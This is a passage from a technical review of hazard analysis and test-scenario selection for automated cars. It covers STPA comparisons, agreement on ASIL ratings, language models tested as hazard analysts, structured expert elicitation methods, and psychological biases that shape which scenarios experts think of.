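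Sixteen developers and test engineers tried the method in four workshops, using ten scenarios from a video of a drive through Hamburg. They came up with 122 difficult conditions, mostly ones that could confuse the car's perception. Only 15 of the conditions appeared in more than one scenario, so an eleventh scenario would probably have added new ones. One participant found it hard to tell when a scenario was "done".

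In the last workshop, the experts listed 20 conditions by taking one scenario through the whole method, then 43 using only the grid, without any scenario, in a session planned for 20 minutes. The earlier practice may have helped them, and nobody checked how many conditions on either list would actually cause problems for a car. Still, this rough comparison provides no evidence that the earlier steps help people think of more conditions. One participant would have preferred to brainstorm first and then use the framework to narrow down the results. The earlier steps do leave a record of the situation and function behind each condition, which makes it easier for a reviewer to see what the team never considered.

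Zhu also tested one condition in a simulator, an oncoming car that pulls out to pass a stopped vehicle. Zhu added it to a scenario that the open-source driving software Apollo already handled, in which its car follows another along a two-lane road. If Apollo fails with the oncoming car added, the new condition is the likely reason. Apollo received perfect information about its surroundings, so the simulation tested planning rather than perception.

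When the oncoming car drove at 9 metres per second, Apollo stopped 16.3 metres away from it. At 11 metres per second, it stopped 5.6 metres away. When the oncoming car started 20 metres further away at that same speed, the two collided. The more distant start meant that the oncoming car pulled out later, when Apollo's car was closer. An engineer who assumed that the nearest start was the worst case would have seen a near miss and no crash. Hazard analysis can provide this scenario in words, but someone still has to search for the dangerous speeds and starting distances.

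### Does STPA find everything?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation against older techniques, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more, and took much less time and money. They cite a website of workshop presentations as evidence. Leveson took part in one of the published comparisons, on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had missed.

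Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used each technique once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each technique and two hours for each analysis. Each group then agreed on one list of software safety requirements for each analysis, so the experiment produced three lists per technique. The table shows the averages.

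| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of requirement types found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA took students 22 minutes longer than FMEA. That goes against the claim that STPA needs far fewer resources, although the students found about a third more requirements with it, and so slightly more per minute. The differences in requirements and the extra time for STPA were statistically significant, but there were only nine lists of requirements, so one unusually good group could have affected the results a lot. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals might do better with a technique they already know. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements and sorted them into types, but did not rate their importance.

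The experiment can't show whether STPA finds everything the other techniques find. The shares in the first row are each technique's requirements divided by the total from all three, and they add up to exactly 100%. That can happen only if no two techniques produced the same requirement, or if the total counts shared requirements more than once. If the lists had nothing in common, STPA missed everything the other two found, which would contradict the handbook. If the total includes duplicates, the shares compare only the lengths of the lists.

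Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, compared STPA with HAZOP on a machine that carries shipping containers around a port among trucks and people on foot. A team of three researchers used STPA and a team of two used HAZOP. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the hazards involved commands that came late or in the wrong order, and both techniques include prompts for those.

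STPA was better at finding cases where the machine worked as designed but the design itself was unsafe. HAZOP can overlook these cases because it looks for departures from the design. STPA also made the team state the context of every hazard. But it required a much better understanding of the method, and it was hard to check whether the diagram of controllers was complete.

This comparison relies on the researchers' own impressions. The teams also exchanged ideas while first agreeing on what to include in the system, which could have made their results more alike. They did not report how many findings they had in common, so readers cannot use the study to estimate what both teams missed. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for its claim, and they did not find enough evidence to say whether STPA could replace HAZOP.

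STPA is a good choice for automated driving, where a car can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, but these studies don't justify dropping the other techniques. Some teams combine them. Teikari describes a Korean project on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The analysts used FMEA to find hazards the software could contribute to, HAZOP to find the parts of the software most likely to be at fault, and fault trees to trace the exact error.

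### How far analysts agree

Once a team has a list of hazards, it must decide which deserve the most attention. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause harm, and controllability means how easily the people involved could avoid that harm. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Events below A get the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

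The table gives the same result as adding the three ratings. Severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 3 make 10, which is level D. A total of 9 is level C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Suppose a fault makes a car brake suddenly in front of a lorry. One engineer might rate controllability as 3 because many lorry drivers would crash, while another might rate it as 2 because most would manage to stop. Their results would then differ by one level.

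Few published studies measure how often engineers disagree. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, report that two engineers agreed on about 90% of the entries they reviewed in a set of 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. The figure includes written descriptions as well as ratings. It is probably close to the best that can be expected, because the reviewers had been trained on the definitions and on difficult examples, and they were checking cases that other engineers had already analysed.

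The 90% agreement figure also doesn't seem to allow for agreement by chance. If two engineers each put a random 80% of cases in one class and the rest in another, they would agree on 68% of cases on average. Since both reviewers worked on the same cases, the figure also doesn't measure whether they would have thought of the same hazards on their own.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Wu and colleagues used these cases to test nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All the cases involve the same malfunction, in which a car produces unintended drive force, but the situation varies in details such as the road, weather, speeds and other road users. For each of 1,000 test cases, the models received these details and three worked examples. They had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, and then rate the danger. Another language model scored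 their descriptions against the engineers' versions. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores agreed closely with those of certified safety engineers.

The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at explaining how the danger would arise. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 0.97 out of 1 for the people at risk, 0.63 for the physical consequences and 0.20 for the chain of events. No model scored above 0.20 for the chain of events, which is the part a tester most needs to recreate the situation. A major source of error was omitting details that made the situation dangerous. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts as often plausible, which makes such omissions easier to miss.

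The ratings were weak too. The best score for the safety level was 0.26 on a 0-to-1 measure that weights rare and common levels equally. Controllability was the hardest of the three ratings, with a best score of 0.22.

The models underestimated danger more often when they had to write out their reasoning before answering. Among events that engineers had rated A, B or C, the share that the models wrongly labelled QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet some models got more levels right overall, with Qwen3.5-122B going from 23.7% to 53.3%. This is probably because QM is a common label in the data, so a model that chooses it more often gets more answers right while missing more real dangers.

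This test provides little evidence about whether language models can find new scenarios, because the question included the malfunction and the situation. Developers have also released stronger models since.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They built free software in which language models carry out parts of an STPA, tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and reported high accuracy. This suggests that the models can save engineers time. But if a model suggests a scenario that the engineers missed, someone has to judge it separately, because the engineers' analysis contains nothing to compare it with.

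*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a form of language-model hazard analysis that uses STPA to check itself. Some checking is needed, because an omission can be hard to see in the finished analysis. If a model skipped one of the car's commands, for instance, an engineer could read a long table of hazards without noticing.

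## Combining the judgments of several experts

An engineer working alone can leave out a scenario without noticing, just as a language model can, so test teams usually consult several people. The teams need a list of scenarios from them and, for each scenario, estimates such as how often it occurs, how badly it could hurt someone and how much testing it deserves.

Teams often list scenarios and estimate how often they occur in the same workshop, but the two tasks call for different methods. A team making a list should keep every contribution, because a scenario that only one expert in ten thinks of, such as a wheel rolling across the motorway, still belongs on the list. A team making an estimate should combine the experts' answers so that individual errors have less influence. If one expert in ten thinks a wheel rolls across the motorway every hundred kilometres, the other nine are probably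 right to disagree.

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed psychological research and concluded that engineers are fairly reliable at spotting a flaw that resembles ones they have seen before, but find it harder to notice that a safety analysis has left something out. Strigini had least confidence in their intuitive estimates of rare events. People learn to make good estimates by seeing many similar cases and finding out whether their estimates were right, and nobody has watched enough systems to recognise one that fails less than once in a billion hours. Strigini admits to favouring sources with a pessimistic view of human judgment, but the argument that good estimates require feedback doesn't depend on those sources.

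### Working alone and in groups

The obvious way for several experts to list test scenarios is to hold a meeting. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and hold back criticism. He claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas this way as when working alone.

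Experiments have mostly found that people produce more ideas working separately than as a group. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) collected 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working alone. The experimenters pooled the ideas of the people working alone and counted duplicates only once. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 experiments. There was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of two.

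In the first of Diehl and Stroebe's own experiments, 48 German school pupils had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Groups of four produced about 28 different ideas on average, while four pupils working alone produced about 74 between them. The average quality was similar, so the pupils working alone also produced more good ideas, about nine compared with two or three.

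In another experiment, Diehl and Stroebe tested whether taking turns was the cause. They put students in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else in their group of four was speaking. Some students could speak only when the lights were off, and others could ignore the lights.

| How the four students worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Alone, without lights | 106 |
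| Alone, with lights they could ignore | 103 |
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Alone, waiting for a turn, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Alone, waiting for a turn, able to hear the others | 38 |

Having to wait their turn was enough to cut the number of ideas people produced by more than half. The groups in one room talked for only 73% of the time, so they had time to say more. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in memory while they wait, which stops them from developing new ones. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference was large. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a later review of three decades of research, also identifies turn-taking as a major reason groups produce fewer ideas.

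Fear of being judged can also reduce the number of ideas. Students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic under normal conditions, but about 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to assess them. Diehl and Stroebe also describe an earlier experiment in which groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed all the others were experienced. A junior tester among senior safety engineers is in much the same position.

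These were mostly students discussing social problems. Safety engineers also need to learn from each other how the system works, and a meeting is a good place for that. A sensible compromise is to explain the system to everyone together, have each person write down scenarios alone, and then meet again to combine the lists.

The nominal group technique follows a similar plan. Participants write down ideas in silence, and a facilitator collects one from each person in turn until none are left. The group discusses the ideas to clarify them, and then everyone votes privately on which matter most. (Psychologists also use "nominal group" for people who work alone and never meet, such as the solitary students above.)

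The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines experts' judgments without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers. The experts can then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. To build a list of test scenarios, the organiser could ask the experts to suggest scenarios in the first round, then to add to the list and rate the scenarios in later rounds.

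Both procedures can do harm if the organiser drops ideas that few experts support. Perhaps only one person mentioned a scenario because everyone else overlooked it, and finding such scenarios is the main reason to ask several people. A vote can help a team decide what to test first, but it's a poor way to decide which scenarios to keep.

### Estimating with the IDEA protocol

Discussion is more useful for estimates, if people commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer individually before the discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

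Suppose a team wants to know how often another car cuts in less than half a second ahead, per 10,000 kilometres of motorway driving. Each expert privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the first two. Experts give the extremes first so that they don't settle on a best guess and then stay close to it.

One expert might give a lower limit of 2, an upper limit of 10 and a best guess of 4, with 60% confidence in the range. Because other experts will choose different confidence levels, the analyst converts every range to the same level, often 80%, by scaling it around the best guess. This expert's lower limit becomes 4 − (4 − 2) × 80/60 = 1.3, and the upper limit becomes 4 + (10 − 4) × 80/60 = 12.

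The experts then see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss why the estimates differ, but they don't have to agree. They often find that they understood the question differently. For example, some counted cars joining from a slip road and others didn't. After the discussion, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a section of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, compared with a true figure of 0.14. Taking the median would have solved most of this problem without discussion, but the team would not have learned why one person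 disagreed.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a larger trial, which gives better evidence. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which estimated 14 future events on the reef. The researchers could check the estimates once the events had happened, and they report that the protocol improved people's judgments. An estimate of how often a rare traffic scenario occurs is harder to check, because a team may wait years for the answer.

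### Cooke's classical model

The IDEA protocol normally gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the method in detail.

The analyst mixes the questions of interest with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. Someone studying motorway scenarios could ask how many cut-ins occurred among the first 100,000 vehicles in the drone recordings that de Gelder and Op den Camp analysed. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day workshop, although many studies have used ten.

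For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values form four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. If there are M seed questions, s is the share of true answers in each interval and p is the expected share, the analyst calculates

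D = 2M × Σ s ln(s / p),

where Σ means adding up the results for all four intervals. A perfect match gives zero, and larger mismatches give larger values. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of D at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score close to zero means that bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

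An expert could be well calibrated simply by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst first sets an overall range for each question, usually by taking the span of all the experts' answers and adding 10% at each end. If r is the share of that range covered by each of the expert's four intervals, the score is

I = Σ p ln(p / r),

averaged over the questions. Suppose the overall range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

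An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. If the calibration score falls below a cutoff, the weight is zero. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. The table uses a cutoff of 0.05 and shows three invented experts who have each answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
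|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 | 0% |

Expert C gave narrow ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them when only a tenth should have. Even without the cutoff, C would have received less than 2% of the weight.

Overconfidence like C's is common. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had a calibration score below 0.05. Only 6.7% of the combined estimates from 74 studies scored that low. This figure includes estimates that gave all experts equal weight, so much of the benefit came simply from combining experts' estimates.

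With ten questions, the calibration score is also quite crude. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with identical outer limits, one of whom also got the middle value exactly right four times. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because of how the method counts a true answer that falls on the boundary between two intervals. They therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05, but the weighting formula uses those differences. If these two experts had the same information score, the less accurate one would get about twice the weight.

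### Does weighting by performance work?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights scored better in 32 of the 33, but they had an advantage because the comparison used the same seed questions used to set them.

For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this strong would be about one in a thousand.

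Performance weights scored better overall because they gave narrower ranges. Their information score was about twice that of equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high, so the product of the two scores was roughly 1.5 times as high. A narrower range may help a team choose between two test plans, but a team that wants to be sure it hasn't underestimated a danger may prefer equal weights, because the wider range is better calibrated.

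Cooke devised the method, and the test used the method's own scoring rule. Other researchers have found weaker results. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen tested performance weights on 14 earlier studies and found them better in nine, which could easily have been chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the analysis to 40.

These critics removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the combined judgment on the removed question. Cooke argues that this procedure is biased against performance weights and illustrates the bias with a coin. One expert says that it lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both get equal weight, and together they correctly put the chance of tails at 50%. But if the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the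 first expert, who gets four times the second's weight. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then scores it on the removed toss, which came up tails. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head.

The objection is sound, and holding back a fifth of the seed questions reduces the problem. But no way of dividing the seed questions can show that experts who do well on them will also do well on the questions of interest. That is a big assumption for driving scenarios, because someone who accurately estimates how often cars cut in may be unable to estimate how often wheels come off.

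Experts who estimate single conditions well may estimate combinations of conditions poorly. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which the experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. To estimate how often spray, dusk and a short gap occur together, an expert has to know how these conditions are related. For example, spray and short gaps may both be more common in heavy traffic. A team that wants to estimate combinations should therefore include seed questions about them.

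### Panels that have ranked driving scenarios

Few published studies have used a formal procedure for expert panels to select or rank driving scenarios, and there is even less evidence on how closely such panels agree.

In *Development of freeway-based test scenarios for applying new car assessment program*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2022) developed motorway tests for South Korea's counterpart to Euro NCAP. They combined the opinions of specialists in traffic safety and automated driving with police reports on 6,951 accidents, because they thought that experts' experience alone would not reflect the variety of real roads. They analysed the text of the reports and sorted the accidents into eight categories, leaving out those caused by drunk drivers. Leaving these out makes sense if the automated car replaces the drunk driver's car, but an automated car may also have to avoid drunk drivers in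 other cars.

The resulting functional scenarios were ranked with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare items two at a time. If an expert considers a stopped car three times as important to test as a cut-in, and a cut-in twice as important as debris, the three scenarios get weights in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. If the same expert then says that debris matters as much as a stopped car, the contradiction shows up in the method's consistency check. A consistent mistake, such as underrating debris in every comparison, does not. The method also ranks only scenarios that someone has already listed.

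*Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a Delphi exercise with 19 researchers from different disciplines. They met for a workshop in February 2020, discussed a set of driving scenarios at length and rated the harms and benefits in each. The organisers ran the survey in three waves and told the panel the results of each wave before starting the next. The panel used both a 4-point and a 10-point scale, to reduce the chance that the scale itself would bias the ratings.

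The exercise shows that a panel can rate driving scenarios over several rounds, but it was meant to judge consequences, not to choose tests. The researchers had also discussed the scenarios face to face before the surveys, so any agreement between their ratings is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately.

### More experts or different experts

Suppose 100 scenarios matter and five experts each independently name half of them. The chance that all five miss a particular scenario is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so their pooled list should contain about 97 of the 100.

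Now suppose 20 of the scenarios don't occur to any of the experts. Each expert still names 50, but all from the other 80, which is 62.5% of them. The chance that all five miss any given one of the 80 is 0.375⁵, or about 0.7%. The pooled list now contains about 79 scenarios.

The team could not detect a shared gap from the individual lists, since each would be as long as it would be without one. The pooled list would even look more complete, because the fifth expert would add only one scenario that the first four had not named, compared with about three if there were no shared gap. A team that stopped consulting experts when new ones had little to add would therefore be more confident in the worse list. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between lists, would miss the gap too.

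Suppose there are 100 relevant scenarios for testing an automated car, and the experts listing them all overlook the same 20. Five more experts who overlook those 20 would bring the list to almost 80 scenarios but could not take it past 80. One person who knew half of the missing scenarios, and nothing else about driving, would add ten. Someone who clears debris from motorways might know them, even without having worked on an automated car.

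Shared errors also limit how much a larger panel can improve estimates. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3 and all the experts are equally accurate, the variance of the average error for n experts is 0.3 + 0.7/n times that of a single expert's error. It falls to 42% with six experts and 36% with twelve, but can't go below 30% however many the team consults. Lowering that limit requires experts whose errors are less correlated.

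Research that Hemming and colleagues cite fits this pattern, with only minor improvements beyond 6 to 12 participants. They recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people who differ in age, gender, culture, life experience, education and specialism, in the hope that they will also think differently. They also warn against relying on status. Experience, publications and recommendations from colleagues can help a team find candidates, but the studies they cite found that these poorly predict who will make good estimates.

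This evidence comes mostly from estimates in fields such as conservation and political forecasting. For scenario lists, the main argument for diversity is still the arithmetic above, which depends on how often the experts miss the same scenarios.

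## Biases in which scenarios experts think of

Experts can overlook the same scenarios because they share a background and ordinary habits of memory and reasoning. A more varied panel may do little to correct those habits. Psychologists and software researchers have measured several of them, mostly in experiments about car breakdowns, causes of death and ordinary computer programs. How far the results apply to automated driving depends on how closely each experiment's task resembles choosing test scenarios.

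### Fault trees with missing branches

Reviewers of a scenario catalogue, like reviewers of a fault tree, have to judge how much is missing from it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of a 1978 article) describes an experiment on how well people do this. Participants looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems.

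Some participants saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. People who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures. The table compares people who saw a shortened tree with the 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full one.

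| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, so the size of that difference is uncertain, and the mechanics still failed to account for most of what was missing.

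In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. If scenario catalogues have the same effect, an incomplete one could make a car look safer than it is. A catalogue with five categories of cut-in and only one for objects on the road could also lead a team to spend too much of its testing time on cut-ins.

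The participants estimated how much was missing from a list, but nobody asked them to name the missing items. The experiment is therefore more relevant to reviewing a list, or deciding that it is long enough, than to writing one. The mechanics also regularly saw cars that wouldn't start and found out why, an advantage that people who test automated cars lack. Strigini concluded that engineers find it hard to notice omissions in a safety analysis, and sees the same difficulty with a set of checks on a design.

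Strigini also warns that the results of small experiments may not apply to any particular expert. They are still counterexamples to the idea that expert intuition is generally reliable, so a company that relies on a reviewer to spot omissions needs some evidence that this reviewer can spot them.

### Why the gap is hard to see

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes that are missing from a fault tree. People may not think of a cause when no branch reminds them of it. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and count it under a branch they can see. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

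Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's background story was and found that trust explained none of the underestimate. They separately studied how people came up with causes and sorted them into categories. Failing to think of causes was a widespread problem, and unclear categories made it worse. A team therefore can't expect to fix the underestimate just by telling its reviewers that the catalogue is only a draft.

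Reviewers therefore need reminders of missing scenarios, such as the guide words in a hazard analysis. Past omissions can also help. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had missed a way that a disaster could happen. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables were too close together. In both cases, a single event disabled equipment that the designers had thought about separately. A reviewer could similarly ask whether dirty spray might cover a car's camera and lidar at once. Slovic's cases are anecdotes chosen after the event, so they don't show how often experts make such mistakes.

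Knowing more about a subject reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the domain were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Novices and experts also seemed to err for different reasons. In one experiment, people asked for more causes of failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. They apparently took the difficulty of thinking of many causes as a sign that few other problems existed. Further experiments found that people with less knowledge relied on how easily causes came to mind, while people with more knowledge relied on the causes themselves.

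Asking junior testers for twenty missing scenarios might therefore make them more confident that nothing is missing. The same request should mislead experienced engineers less, because they are more likely to pay attention to the scenarios they came up with.

### Dramatic events and familiar numbers

People use the availability heuristic when they judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it. This often works because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason.

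Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to compare 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, participants chose the cause they thought killed more people in the United States and estimated how many times more. They usually chose correctly if one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

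These mistakes resembled the pattern of news coverage. Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis of two American newspapers, which printed more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about fatal diseases, even though diseases killed about 16 times as many people. People's estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in the papers, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 after controlling for how common each cause was. The coverage may have influenced people's beliefs, or editors and readers may have found the same deaths interesting.

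In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about these biases and asked them to avoid them, but the participants couldn't. A short warning at the start of a scenario workshop is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Safety engineers learn about danger from crash investigations, accident reports and videos of other companies' cars. These sources contain far more dramatic failures than small misjudgments at ordinary junctions. This probably affects the scenarios that engineers suggest, but the study of deaths doesn't prove that it does, because participants judged causes that the researchers had listed and weren't asked to name any themselves. The study applies more directly to estimates, such as the exposure ratings in a hazard analysis or a panel's view of which scenarios are most common.

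Experience can also limit how extreme a scenario people consider. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains seemed to treat the losses from recent floods as the most they should worry about. An engineer who has never seen a car cut in less than five metres ahead might likewise choose five metres as the shortest distance to test.

A number that people have just heard can also bias their estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one version of the study of deaths, some participants were first told that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and others that 1,000 died from electrocution. Those given the smaller number gave lower estimates for most other causes, in some cases by a factor of five. Engineers who start from the parameter ranges in a regulation may likewise stay too close to them. As a precaution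 borrowed from the IDEA protocol, each engineer can write down the extremes before seeing anyone else's.

### Testing what the specification describes

Testers also tend to choose tests that should succeed if their belief about the system is right, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994), Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues report two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. Participants tended to test only what the specification said the program should do. Greater expertise and a more complete specification reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

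*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports that for every test that challenged a program, testers ran about four to show that it worked. Skilled computer scientists without a specification invented one to test and showed the same bias. The researchers also found signs that testers were less biased when the program contained visible errors.

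A ratio of four to one might be right for a program with many specified functions and few other ways to fail. So to show bias, researchers need to know how many tests of each kind were possible.

*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) brings together four experiments that compare two kinds of test in relative terms. In the original experiment, at the University of Oulu in Finland, 42 master's students designed tests for an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. A test was "consistent" if it checked something in the specification and "inconsistent" if it checked something the specification left open. If a specification states only that a phone number field accepts digits, typing digits is a consistent test, and typing the plus sign of an international number is an inconsistent one.

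The researchers identified 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones. If a student designed c consistent tests and i inconsistent ones, the student's bias was

z = c/18 − i/50.

A student with six consistent tests and two inconsistent ones would score 0.33 − 0.04 = 0.29, and one who covered the same share of both kinds would score zero. All 42 students scored above zero, even though their lecturers had specifically taught them to think of inconsistent tests.

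The researchers' own list also had gaps. They had thought of 37 inconsistent tests before the experiment, and the students added another 13, so the researchers had missed at least a quarter of the inconsistent tests even though they were deliberately looking for cases outside the specification. The students added no consistent tests, because the researchers had already found all of those in the specification.

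Test engineers for automated cars work from similar documents, so the same bias could keep them from testing whatever those documents leave out.

### Time pressure

In the Oulu experiment, half the students had an hour, and the other half had 30 minutes and regular reminders of how little time remained. The students with less time felt more pressure, but their average bias was slightly lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

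Salman and colleagues got a different result when they combined this experiment with three replications. Across all four experiments, testers were clearly biased towards the specification, and time pressure significantly increased the bias. The results varied between sites for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The bias is therefore better established than the effect of time pressure on it.

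Time pressure can also make testers more efficient. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment on manual testing in which people under pressure found fewer defects overall but more per unit of time. In another experiment, people designing tests under pressure were also more efficient, with no measurable loss of quality. A team with a day of experts' time might therefore do better with several short sessions than one long one, especially if each session involves different people. But if pressure also makes people stick more closely to the specification, they could be saving time by skipping unusual cases.

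Salman and colleagues suggest that companies leave the consistent tests to automation and have people focus on the inconsistent ones. Neurohr and colleagues recommend similar automated support for driving tests.

### When positive tests are useful

Positive tests are sometimes the best ones to run. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in the 1980s that it depends on how a person's belief is wrong. They discussed a puzzle by Peter Wason in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Told that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule, many guess that the numbers must be even and go up by two. They try 8, 10, 12, which also fits. The real rule is any three rising numbers, so positive tests of this guess always succeed and never show that it is too narrow. If the real rule also required every number to be below 50, the guess would be too broad in that respect, and the positive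 test 60, 62, 64 would expose the mistake.

In safety testing, the dangerous mistake is to overestimate the range of situations in which a car is safe. Suppose a team thinks its car can handle light rain, but the car can do so only in daylight. Tests in light rain at different times of day will reveal the problem, while tests in heavy rain won't. The team needs plenty of tests that it expects the car to pass, and they must vary enough to include driving at night.

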